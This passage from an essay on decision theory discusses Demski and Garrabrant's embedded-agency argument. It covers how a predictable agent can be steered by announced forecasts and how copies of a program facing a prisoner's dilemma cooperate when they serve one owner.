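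Demski and Garrabrant give a more general reason to expect these problems. They compare a person playing a video game with a robot that is part of the world it acts on. Nothing in the game can examine the player, but other reasoners in the robot's world can think about the robot just as it thinks about them. That world may also contain copies or good models of the robot. Aryal and colleagues add that users, markets and institutions form expectations about a system and respond to them.

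Being predictable can also make an agent easy to manipulate. Suppose a trading program would sell if it heard a reliable forecast that it would sell, and buy if it heard a reliable forecast that it would buy. Either forecast would come true, so someone who knew this could control the program by choosing which one to announce. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent can defend itself by how it responds to forecasts. If the program always did the opposite of what it heard, nobody could announce an accurate forecast to it.

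The commenter's doubts therefore apply less to software than to people. Ahmed's remark is about people, whom nobody can copy. Successful software, as Oesterheld notes, normally exists in many copies, and the commenter accepted that simple programs could play the prisoner's dilemma against their own copies.

Many interactions between copies of a system don't require a new decision theory. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal reasoners defect if each cares only about its own points. But if both work for one company and care about the total, they cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 3 to 4 when the other cooperates and from 2 to 3 when the other defects. Causal decision theory is more likely to do badly when the copies serve rival owners, or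 when an outside predictor can benefit from knowing what the system will do.

Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that developers may build powerful systems while using the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is. They don't claim that systems will fail because they are "bad at counterfactuals", and they mostly don't try to link particular puzzles to particular failures. Their concern is a good reason to study Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't tell developers which rule to install.
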